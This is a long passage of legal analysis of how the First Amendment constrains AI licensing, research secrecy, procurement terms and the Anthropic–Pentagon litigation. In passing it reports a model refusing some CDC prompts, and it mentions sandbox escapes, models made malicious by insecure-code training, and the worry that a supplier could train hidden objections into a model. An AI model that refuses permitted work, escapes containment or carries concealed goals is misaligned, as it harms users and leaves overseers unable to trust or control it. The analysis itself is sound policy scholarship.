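A licensing law also needs clear criteria. Birmingham, Alabama, convicted the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth of marching without a permit, which the city could refuse for reasons as broad as "decency" or "convenience". In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court required such permit laws to have "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

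The Court requires fewer procedural safeguards in licensing when officials do not judge what anyone says. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the city would not license a sexually oriented business until health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises, and it set no deadline for the inspections. Six justices found the scheme invalid. Three of them thought a deadline and prompt court review would be enough, and that the city did not have to start the court case itself, because it was not passing judgment on particular books or films. The precedent is awkward for an AI agency that withholds a licence until its testers have finished.

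*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) is the best precedent for the government. Chicago required a permit for park gatherings of more than 50 people, and a group planning rallies for legal marijuana argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the rule applied to football matches and picnics as much as to rallies. Mark concludes that content-neutral licences do not need procedural safeguards. However, the Court still required standards clear enough to guide the official and let a judge review the decision, and Chicago already had to decide within 28 days and explain refusals. The case also concerned a shared public space, which two crowds cannot use at once, so a court might not extend it to software.

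### How exposed each licence would be

A training run does not communicate anything to anyone, so a licence to start one resembles a permit for a chemical plant. If the First Amendment does not cover training, neither *Freedman* nor *Thomas* applies. Mark thinks the code of training algorithms is probably protected, because engineers write it, read it and discuss it. But a company barred from running the code at a huge scale can still publish it.

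Barthold raises a better objection, that a developer's training choices are a form of editorial control. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) warns that regulating what goes into the documents that set a model's values raises First Amendment problems. An agency that refused a training licence because it disliked those values would be acting as a censor. It can avoid this problem by judging only security, containment and testing plans. It would have little else to judge before training, because there would be no model to test yet.

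A licence for internet access is more open to a First Amendment challenge, because refusing one stops users from getting the model's answers. The government can cite *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which involved a company that sold software telling people when to buy and sell currency futures and urged them to follow its signals mechanically. The Second Circuit compared the signals to commands given to a machine and upheld a requirement that the company register as a trading adviser. That reasoning suits an agent that executes trades or logs into a network, but not a chatbot that explains the causes of the First World War.

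The standard a model must meet to get this licence matters more than the application process. It could test what an agent does, such as breaking out of its sandbox and into a hospital's network, or what a model writes, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. Mark accepts that such instructions would still be speech, so a court might apply strict scrutiny to a test for them. He expects the government could still win, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* it did not have to prove that the terrorist groups were planning an imminent attack. That is possible, but the test would be much broader than the ban in *Holder*. *Chiles*, decided after Mark wrote, also makes it harder to defend the test as a rule about conduct.

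Mark raises the further complication that a safety test can change parts of a model that nobody meant to regulate. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious in unrelated conversations. Safety training might similarly shift a model's politics. A court would probably treat an accidental shift as an incidental burden, but a developer would certainly bring evidence of it.

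A licence to publish weights is the most open of the three to a free-speech challenge, because every refusal stops a publication. Whether weights are speech remains unsettled. At one extreme, a Lawfare essay argues that language models are "pure speech" because they model human expression, while a model of protein folding gets only the protection given to scientific data. If courts agreed, the government could license a protein model far more easily than a chatbot, even if the protein model were more useful for designing a toxin.

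The Commerce Department seems never to have accepted that it lacked the power to license publication. When it exempted published weights from its January 2025 export rule, it explained that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The word "currently" suggests that the department might have decided differently about a more dangerous model. The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files and the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley* both contradict the article's claim that courts have consistently protected code and apply strict scrutiny to prior restraints on it.

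### Building safeguards into a licence for weights

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

Procedural safeguards seem worth adding to a licensing law because they would reduce its legal risk and burden the government only slightly. If the courts eventually hold that model weights are not speech, the government will have followed a somewhat stricter procedure than it needed to. But if they hold that weights are speech, they could strike down the entire law for lacking safeguards. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a city's permit rule for newspaper racks without first applying for a permit, because the rule gave the mayor too much discretion. Safeguards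 would also make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, which is useful whether or not weights are speech.

A law along these lines might work as follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. **Published criteria.** The law states what counts as failing, for example that testers can use the model to take over a simulated hospital network without expert help. It forbids officials to consider the model's opinions.
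2. **A deadline.** The agency has 30 days from a complete application. Its own delay does not stop the clock.
3. **The burden of proof.** The developer must run specified tests and hand over the results. If the agency wants to refuse, it must give written reasons, go to court within five days, and prove that the model fails the criteria.
4. **Prompt court review.** A judge rules within three weeks, after a closed hearing if the evidence would help attackers. The weights stay unpublished until then.

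The third step involves a real sacrifice for safety. Under *Freedman*, uncertainty favours release, and the worst cases are likely to be uncertain ones. Many safety advocates would therefore prefer the developer to prove that its model is safe. Requiring the developer to produce the test results reduces the problem, since the government would at least have some evidence to start with.

A fast and fair hearing also would not make a licensing law constitutional if the law made developers suppress protected speech. Maryland could still ban some films after *Freedman* only because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity.

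A developer should also normally get a hearing before losing its licence. Mark draws this from *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a due process case unrelated to speech. Georgia had suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after accidents without considering whether they were at fault. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the Supreme Court allowed in 1908 when Chicago seized spoiled poultry from a warehouse.

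A federal licence would have to come from Congress. The Supreme Court now expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and Mark finds no existing agency with the power to license frontier models. Thorlin (2026) similarly argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

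### Whether safety tests can meet a deadline

Experience in 2026 suggests that officials can evaluate a model's hacking ability within weeks. OpenAI received the go-ahead to launch GPT-5.6 broadly twelve days after its limited release, and Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after eighteen days. Testers can run hacking tests automatically on isolated networks and repeat them the next day.

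In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has not appreciably slowed model releases. He favours a formal licence limited to the largest models over improvised vetoes. But companies faced no consequences for doing badly in the tests he describes. Once a failed test can block a product worth billions of dollars, the company will dispute the method and the testers will want to be more certain before they report.

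Biological capabilities are harder to test quickly. To find out whether a model helps untrained people do laboratory work, researchers have to recruit participants, teach them basic safety and watch them for weeks or months. Written questions about pathogens are much faster, but they measure knowledge rather than success in the laboratory. An agency relying on such questions might not meet its burden of proof in court.

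There are two sensible ways to give testers more time. They could start on unfinished versions of the model, especially if the agency already knows about it from a training licence. The law could also allow access over the internet after a short review and require a longer one before the company publishes the weights. People could use the model in the meantime, which lightens the burden on speech, and the agency could learn from real misuse. The longer review would still need a limit, because a six-month wait might be close to a ban if newer models have made the weights obsolete by then.

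The law also has to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval is tolerable for internet access, because the agency can seek to suspend the model later, but it is much riskier for releasing weights. One compromise would let the agency ask a judge for a single extension if it identifies a specific result it needs more time to check. A court might accept that more readily than a power to extend the deadline at will.

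Writing the criteria could take longer than applying them. By Mark's account, a significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. That is seven months or more, not counting drafting. The forms that developers fill in need separate approval, and the steps he lists for that add up to almost nine months.

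Mark wants Congress to exempt the agency from most of this. An exemption would let the criteria keep up with the models, but the public would lose its chance to object before a bad criterion takes effect. To keep more of both the speed and the public input, Congress could write a standard such as the ability to disrupt a hospital or power station into the statute, and let the agency update only the tests that measure it.

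### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers. Hardly anyone thinks these rules violate the First Amendment. In May 2026, a Lawfare podcast discussed whether FDA-style licensing is inevitable for frontier models. If the government may require proof that a drug is safe, supporters of licensing can reasonably ask why it may not require the same for a model that could help start an epidemic.

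Comparing a model to a drug or a machine works well when the model acts on the world. A blood pressure pill works whether or not the patient has read the label, and an AI system can steer a drone without persuading anybody. But calling a model a machine does not settle whether a state may license it, because a printing press is also a machine. A state may inspect the wiring of a press, but it may not require a licence to print. England required such licences until 1695, and that system was a main target of the early arguments for a free press.

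Drug and aviation rules also face free-speech objections when they restrict information. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted an approved medicine for unapproved uses, because the government had prosecuted him for what he said. Aviation rules can raise a similar problem, because a licence to fly a drone can determine who gets to film. In 2014, the FAA banned commercial drone flights except by a few exempted companies. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, counted 45 other applicants, including one who wanted to gather news, and asked whether the agency had too much discretion to favour one speaker over another.

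Television is a closer comparison than medicine because stations do almost nothing except communicate. The Supreme Court has allowed the Federal Communications Commission to license them because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. That reason does not apply to chatbots, which can answer questions at the same time without interference.

The analogy therefore supports a licence that tests for dangerous actions much more than one that tests for dangerous sentences. It also obscures a difference in the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective, but if the First Amendment covers a model's release and officials judge its content, *Freedman* puts the burden on the government.

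### Classifying AI research

The government can already keep its own AI research secret. A classification law would also stop a university group or a private company from publishing research it funded itself. The law might cover, for instance, a method that makes training much cheaper or one that removes a model's safeguards.

Research papers are plainly speech because they use words, equations and diagrams to explain something to readers. A court would not need the arguments over code and weights to reach that conclusion. In a Lawfare essay on model weights, Rozenshtein recalls that the State Department had refused Daniel Bernstein permission to share his academic paper as well as his encryption program. The trial judge held that the paper was speech and that the restriction on it was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

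Mark's model for a classification law is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act restricts all data on designing and making nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment it exists until officials release it. A physicist working alone at home could break the law by publishing an original idea about weapon design.

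The only court to rule squarely on that system sided with the government. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The judge found the danger grave enough to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article. One trial judge's order is weak support for a new secrecy law, and the outcome shows how easily others can work out a secret that rests on public science.

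Physical barriers have also reinforced nuclear secrecy, because someone who understands the design of a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard. Mark points out that the barriers to developing AI are much lower. Controlling AI would therefore depend more on the secrecy rule itself, and the police would find that rule harder to enforce.

The requirement of direct and immediate damage is the hardest part to meet. A paper on cheaper training hurts nobody on the day it appears. Another group would have to understand it, find the computers, train a model and then misuse it. Mark wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destructive power. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened that point, but they are evidence about models, and a court would want evidence that publishing the paper itself would cause the damage. The government's best case would be against short,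 reliable instructions for getting expert help with a biological weapon from a model that millions of people have already downloaded. Even then, the researchers would say that defenders need to know about the flaw. Mark therefore advises against blanket bans and would limit secrecy to threats that meet the Pentagon Papers standard.

Of the measures legislators might seriously consider, requiring state approval to publish AI research is the most exposed to a free-speech challenge. Refusing a licence for model weights at least keeps a working system out of circulation, but refusing to let a paper be published only keeps people from reading it, and the state does so because of what they would learn.

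The government has a far easier case against people who agreed to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review and let the government take the profits from a book he had published without submitting it. A similar promise could bind the staff of a classified AI project, but not a graduate student who made the same discovery independently.

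## Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, procurement terms and informal pressure

The government can shape AI by agreement, just as it can control what a former CIA officer publishes because the officer signed a secrecy agreement. An agency can buy only from companies that guard their model weights, and an official can phone a company and ask it to postpone a release. Neither method needs a new law, so a developer may have no rule to challenge in court.

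In 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to try to remove Anthropic's safety limits. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, which have reached opposite conclusions about whether the government punished it for its speech.

### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, permitted offensive cyber operations but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous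 attacks reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Both limits were only contractual, since Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its terms.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation online and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on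 3 March.

The Pentagon relied on two laws about the security of government computer systems. A 2010 law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case in San Francisco and another in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

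### What each side says about the motive

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may drop Claude and buy from a company that accepts its terms. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the San Francisco case, said so in March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. But the government may not punish a contractor for its opinions, as the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the case of a Kansas trash hauler who lost a county contract after criticizing the county board. Courts weigh the contractor's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interests as a customer. The justices did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

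To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way if Anthropic had not spoken.

The government says the Pentagon would have acted against Anthropic even if the company had not spoken publicly. It argues that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing federal work, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company turned down its terms. It adds that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the dispute became public, which would be odd if it wanted to punish the company for going public.

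The Pentagon argues that because nobody can fully inspect a large model, a supplier with moral objections to some military operations could train those objections into the next version, and the Pentagon's tests might miss the change. Officials said they had lost trust in Anthropic because Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 and an Anthropic executive had questioned the model's use in a military operation. By the Pentagon's account, the company had also proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits. Cancelling the Pentagon's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply.

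Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential military technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do.

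Anthropic's best evidence comes from the Pentagon's own statements. The designation is based on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained in his post of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

Officials also did not act as if they feared sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. The day after he signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic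 had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation.

### Opposite rulings

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Michael called the decision "a disgrace". On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim and most of its other claims. MeriTalk reports that the judgment permanently blocks the designation but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

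Lin decided that the lenient balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply. That test is for a government managing its own contracts, but here the government had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private firms not to do business with it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors. Lin added that Anthropic would win even under *Umbehr*, because the measures went far beyond what the risk of a tampered model could justify.

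A group of free-speech organizations had asked for a broader ruling. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) argues that Claude's safeguards are Anthropic's expression, and that the demand to remove them therefore violated the First Amendment even without retaliation. Lin did not rule on that argument. Supporters of AI safety rules might not want it to succeed, because it would also imply that an agency interferes with a supplier's expression when it makes the supplier add safeguards.

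Refusing to supply something is also different from stating the reasons for refusing. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to be complicit is not automatically punishing it for speech, but it treats the officials' insults in this case as near-admissions that Anthropic's views were part of what annoyed them.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view from the start, and on 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. They weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)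 reprints part of the order, in which the judges already called Anthropic's refusal the impetus for the designation.

On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed the kind of security risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On the First Amendment, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's rejection of contract terms, not its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

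The two courts seem to disagree more about the government's motive than about the law of retaliation. They also reviewed different measures. Lin ruled on the President's ban, the order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 act. The government has a very weak defense of an order that it admits no statute allowed. Its case for keeping Claude out of military systems is much stronger, because a commander could reasonably want a supplier with no reservations. Even there, Michael's complaint about the press is hard to reconcile with the claim that publicity made no difference.

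For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, complains that contractors can no longer tell what makes them a risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request was known at the start of December.

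### Buying safety

*Umbehr* limits how the government may respond to a contractor's speech, and other cases limit the terms it may attach to money or contracts. Lawyers call a term an unconstitutional condition if it requires the recipient to give up a constitutional right.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the government paid clinics for family planning on condition that they did not advise patients about abortion within the funded project. The Supreme Court upheld the condition 5–4. The government was deciding what to pay for, and the clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes with other money.

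*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) reached the opposite result. Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement 6–2 because a group cannot profess a belief in its funded work and disown it everywhere else. (The 2020 ruling about the rights of foreign organizations came from the same litigation.) The government may therefore define the project it pays for, but it may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside that project. Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, since officials can describe almost any condition as part of the project.

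Most safety terms are clearly permitted. An agency can require a supplier to pass hacking tests, keep the weights on guarded servers, and report a break-in within three days, because these terms concern the quality of what the agency is buying and the reports go to a customer who needs them. The Pentagon already buys this way. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test new versions of Claude before anyone uses them in operations.

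Through contracts, the government can obtain statements that a legislature would struggle to compel. The part of California's SB 53 most exposed to a compelled-speech challenge is the duty to publish an opinion on whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. An agency that orders the same assessment as part of a purchase is paying for a service, as it would when buying a consultant's report.

Contract terms raise legal difficulties when they cover models the government does not buy. If a contract required the supplier to guard the weights of every model it makes, the supplier might object that procurement law does not allow such a broad term, but *Alliance for Open Society* would not help it much, because the term regulates security rather than speech. If the contract forbade the company to release any open-weight model, the company could raise the unsettled argument that publishing weights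 is speech. If the contract forbade the company's executives to criticize the government's AI policy, the company would have an easy First Amendment claim.

The boundary of a project is harder to find with software than it was in *Rust*. A clinic can counsel some patients in one building and others across the street, but a developer often sells the same weights to an agency and to the public. A contract term about how the model answers questions then changes the answers everyone gets. The problem is smaller if the company can make a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, its line of models for national-security customers.

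Government purchasing has two weaknesses as safety policy that are unrelated to the First Amendment. It binds only companies that want the government's business, although the pressure can put more revenue at risk than the contract is worth. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the company estimated that the government's full set of measures against it would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Contract terms are also easy to reverse. In January 2026, Hegseth needed no legislative vote to tell the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

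### The order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that models should not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt. A supplier that breaks the terms and does not fix the breach may have to pay for removing its model.

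If these rules applied to every chatbot in the country, they would discriminate by viewpoint and courts would almost certainly strike them down. They are much easier to defend as purchasing rules. An agency that uses a model to draft letters or answer taxpayers' questions is choosing its own words, and under *Rust* it need not pay for a message it dislikes. The order covers only federal purchases and acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

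Its vagueness is a more serious problem, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a similarly vague instruction to consider "decency" when awarding arts grants, reasoning that the government can be less precise as a patron than as a lawmaker. It also warned that the government may not use subsidies to penalize disfavoured viewpoints. An agency could lawfully reject a model that lectures its staff about politics, but it would have a much weaker case for rejecting a satisfactory government version because the company's public chatbot or chief executive leaned left.

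### Telling a request from a threat

Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not use threats to suppress speech that they have no power to ban. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. The notices thanked distributors for their cooperation and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer would visit to ask what they had done. Although the commission could not ban books itself, the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore such notices.

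*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on a speaker's business partners. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. It discussed four considerations that lower courts use to identify a threat, none of which is decisive alone:

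- the official's words and tone;
- whether the official has power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

A third party who sues over the pressure also has to show that it caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing. To get an injunction, they had to link a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's treatment of their posts and show that it would probably happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' messages, so a court could not tell whether the pressure had caused a given removal.

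### Asking a company to delay a model

The White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 are not known to have mentioned any penalty, so a court would probably find that they made a request rather than a threat. The argument for a threat is that the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI would have understood the risk of refusing without being told. In February the President had warned Anthropic that he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if it did not help with the changeover to other suppliers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. EFF also says that companies now know they must go along or face similar consequences.

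A challenger would have to prove more than a threat, because the First Amendment limits coercion only when speech is involved. Insurance is not speech, but Vullo allegedly pressured insurers to silence gun advocates. The officials who approached OpenAI seem to have worried about hacking, so a challenger would have to persuade a court that the First Amendment protects releasing or using a model. Someone challenging a request that the model stop criticizing the President's tariffs would not face this obstacle.

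It is also unclear who would sue, since OpenAI needs the officials' goodwill. A customer left off the list could trace its loss to the government more easily than the users in *Murthy* could, because there was only one request and one release. But the restriction was brief, so the customer would need to show that another was coming.

Suing officials for damages afterwards is barely possible. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over First Amendment retaliation. State officials are easier to sue but often have immunity. After the NRA won in the Supreme Court, the Second Circuit granted Vullo immunity in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

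The government avoids most speech problems by buying tested and well-guarded models, but a statute requiring the same precautions would mostly avoid them too, so the main advantage of procurement is speed. When officials use contracts or phone calls to influence what a model says or what its maker says in public, the First Amendment still applies but is harder to enforce. Anthropic could bring its case because the President and the defense secretary had posted their reasons online and an under secretary had put his in a memo. If they had quietly let the contract lapse, Anthropic would have had almost no evidence to show a judge.

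## Which measures free-speech organisations oppose and which they accept

In June 2026 FIRE, EFF and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, signed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. Free-speech groups are less united on AI safety laws and have no known position on many of them.

Opposition from free-speech organisations matters because they bring lawsuits, file briefs and lobby legislators, but it does not reliably predict how a law will do in court. EFF opposes export controls on models, although the Second Circuit upheld licence rules for military technical data in *Stagg*. Conversely, SB 53's duty to publish the results of risk assessments is open to a compelled-speech challenge, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed none of the main free-speech groups among the bill's registered supporters or opponents in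 September 2025. The opposition came from business, with three trade associations complaining in a joint letter about million-dollar fines for paperwork errors, weak protection for trade secrets, and the lack of a grace period for fixing mistakes. The letter, as the committee reprinted it, does not mention the First Amendment.

### Positions by measure

The table covers EFF, FIRE, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Knight Institute, Cato, and TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. A dash means that the group has no known public position on the measure from 2025 or 2026, which does not imply that it accepts the measure. The TechFreedom and Cato columns are each based on one writer's work, which may not represent the whole organization.

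| Measure | EFF | FIRE | ACLU | CDT | Knight Institute | TechFreedom | Cato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Reports to government | — | Objects to risk assessments | — | — | — | — | — |
| Published reports | — | Objects to subjective ones | — | — | Wants lenient review | Wants strict review, with exceptions | — |
| Whistleblower protection | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
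| Liability | Wants free-speech limits | Opposes broad developer liability | Wants hacking law read narrowly | Wants free-speech limits | Wants hacking law read narrowly | Objects to private suits under one chatbot law | — |
| Output rules | Opposes a chatbot ban for minors | Opposes | — | — | — | Opposes most | — |
| Licensing | — | — | — | — | — | — | Wants Congress to set the rules |
| Export controls | Opposes | — | — | Wary on open weights (2024) | — | — | Opposes the June letter |

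All seven groups have said nothing about security duties, perhaps because no American statute yet sets a minimum standard for guarding model weights. They have also said nothing about whistleblowers, which is more surprising because SB 53 overrides agreements that keep employees quiet, and a free-speech group would be expected to welcome that.

Rules on what AI systems may output draw the most opposition. In early 2026 FIRE criticized bills that would restrict political deepfakes, require disclaimers on AI-generated material, or forbid training chatbots to give "emotional support". Barthold, writing for TechFreedom in March, criticized a New York bill that would stop chatbots from giving substantive advice in fields such as medicine and law. He would instead ban chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a professional licence. He also quotes a November 2025 article in which EFF opposed the GUARD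 Act, a federal bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots.

Barthold accepts some output rules. He thinks a state may stop chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with minors, and that a duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line could survive strict scrutiny. But he rejects any duty to end such a conversation. He also objects to letting users sue over missed referrals, because companies would protect themselves by referring users who don't need it. For similar reasons, he might accept a narrow rule against helping someone grow a pathogen, but he does not discuss one when he reviews particular bills, most of which concern expert advice or minors.

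### Disagreements over disclosure, liability and export controls

The groups disagree most sharply about disclosure requirements. The Knight Institute wants courts to review California's training-data law leniently. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to a required disclosure unless it concerns a sale and prevents deception. Nutrition labels and most securities filings meet both conditions. He argues that an hourly reminder that a chatbot is not human does not, because children already know they are not talking to a person.

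In its slides for Kentucky legislators, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), FIRE classes risk assessments as compelled speech, along with watermarks and labels. It warns that courts often strike down disclosures that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome. FIRE cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the reports would have gone to the state in confidence, so it might also object to the confidential risk summaries that SB 53 requires. Its reasoning does not obviously extend to incident reports, since a notice that someone stole a model's weights is neither subjective nor editorial.

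On liability, FIRE (2025) argued that existing law already addresses most of legislators' concerns, and it has since criticized sweeping liability for what third parties do with AI tools. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), a FIRE article, opens with a mushroom encyclopedia whose publisher was not held liable. In their *Garcia* brief, CDT and EFF argued for free-speech limits on damages suits. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She thought some of what developers do is expressive, but rejected the claims that all AI output is speech or that none of it is.

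The groups have also begun to discuss AI agents that post without human direction. *Of Slop and Swarms*, a post on the Knight Institute's blog, asks whether First Amendment law could borrow copyright law's requirement of a meaningful human contribution. (The post does not represent the Institute's position.) Such a test would let a state restrict swarms of automated accounts during an election while protecting a person who writes with a chatbot's help. But it would require proof of the human contribution, and Lawfare warns that denying protection to AI output could reduce anonymity and increase surveillance, since officials may use a person's identity as evidence of authorship. Barthold would give even undirected posts some protection, because people have a right to read what agents write to each other.

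EFF and Cato's Kevin Frazier both opposed the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, but for different reasons. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objected that nobody outside the government knew the rule in advance, that its legal basis was doubtful, and that it singled out one company when others offered similar models. Congress could meet most of these objections by passing a law with published standards that applied to every developer. Frazier wants Congress to pass a framework for AI, but does not say whether it should include licences.

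A clear statute would not fully satisfy EFF, which also objects to depriving the public of the best tools. EFF wants AI rules to respond to real risks and burden the public no more than necessary, and it criticized the administration for cutting back rules on AI-enabled attacks on government systems. In June, it called finding and exploiting software flaws "hardly a new feat" for a language model. That remark looks less reassuring since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a month later.

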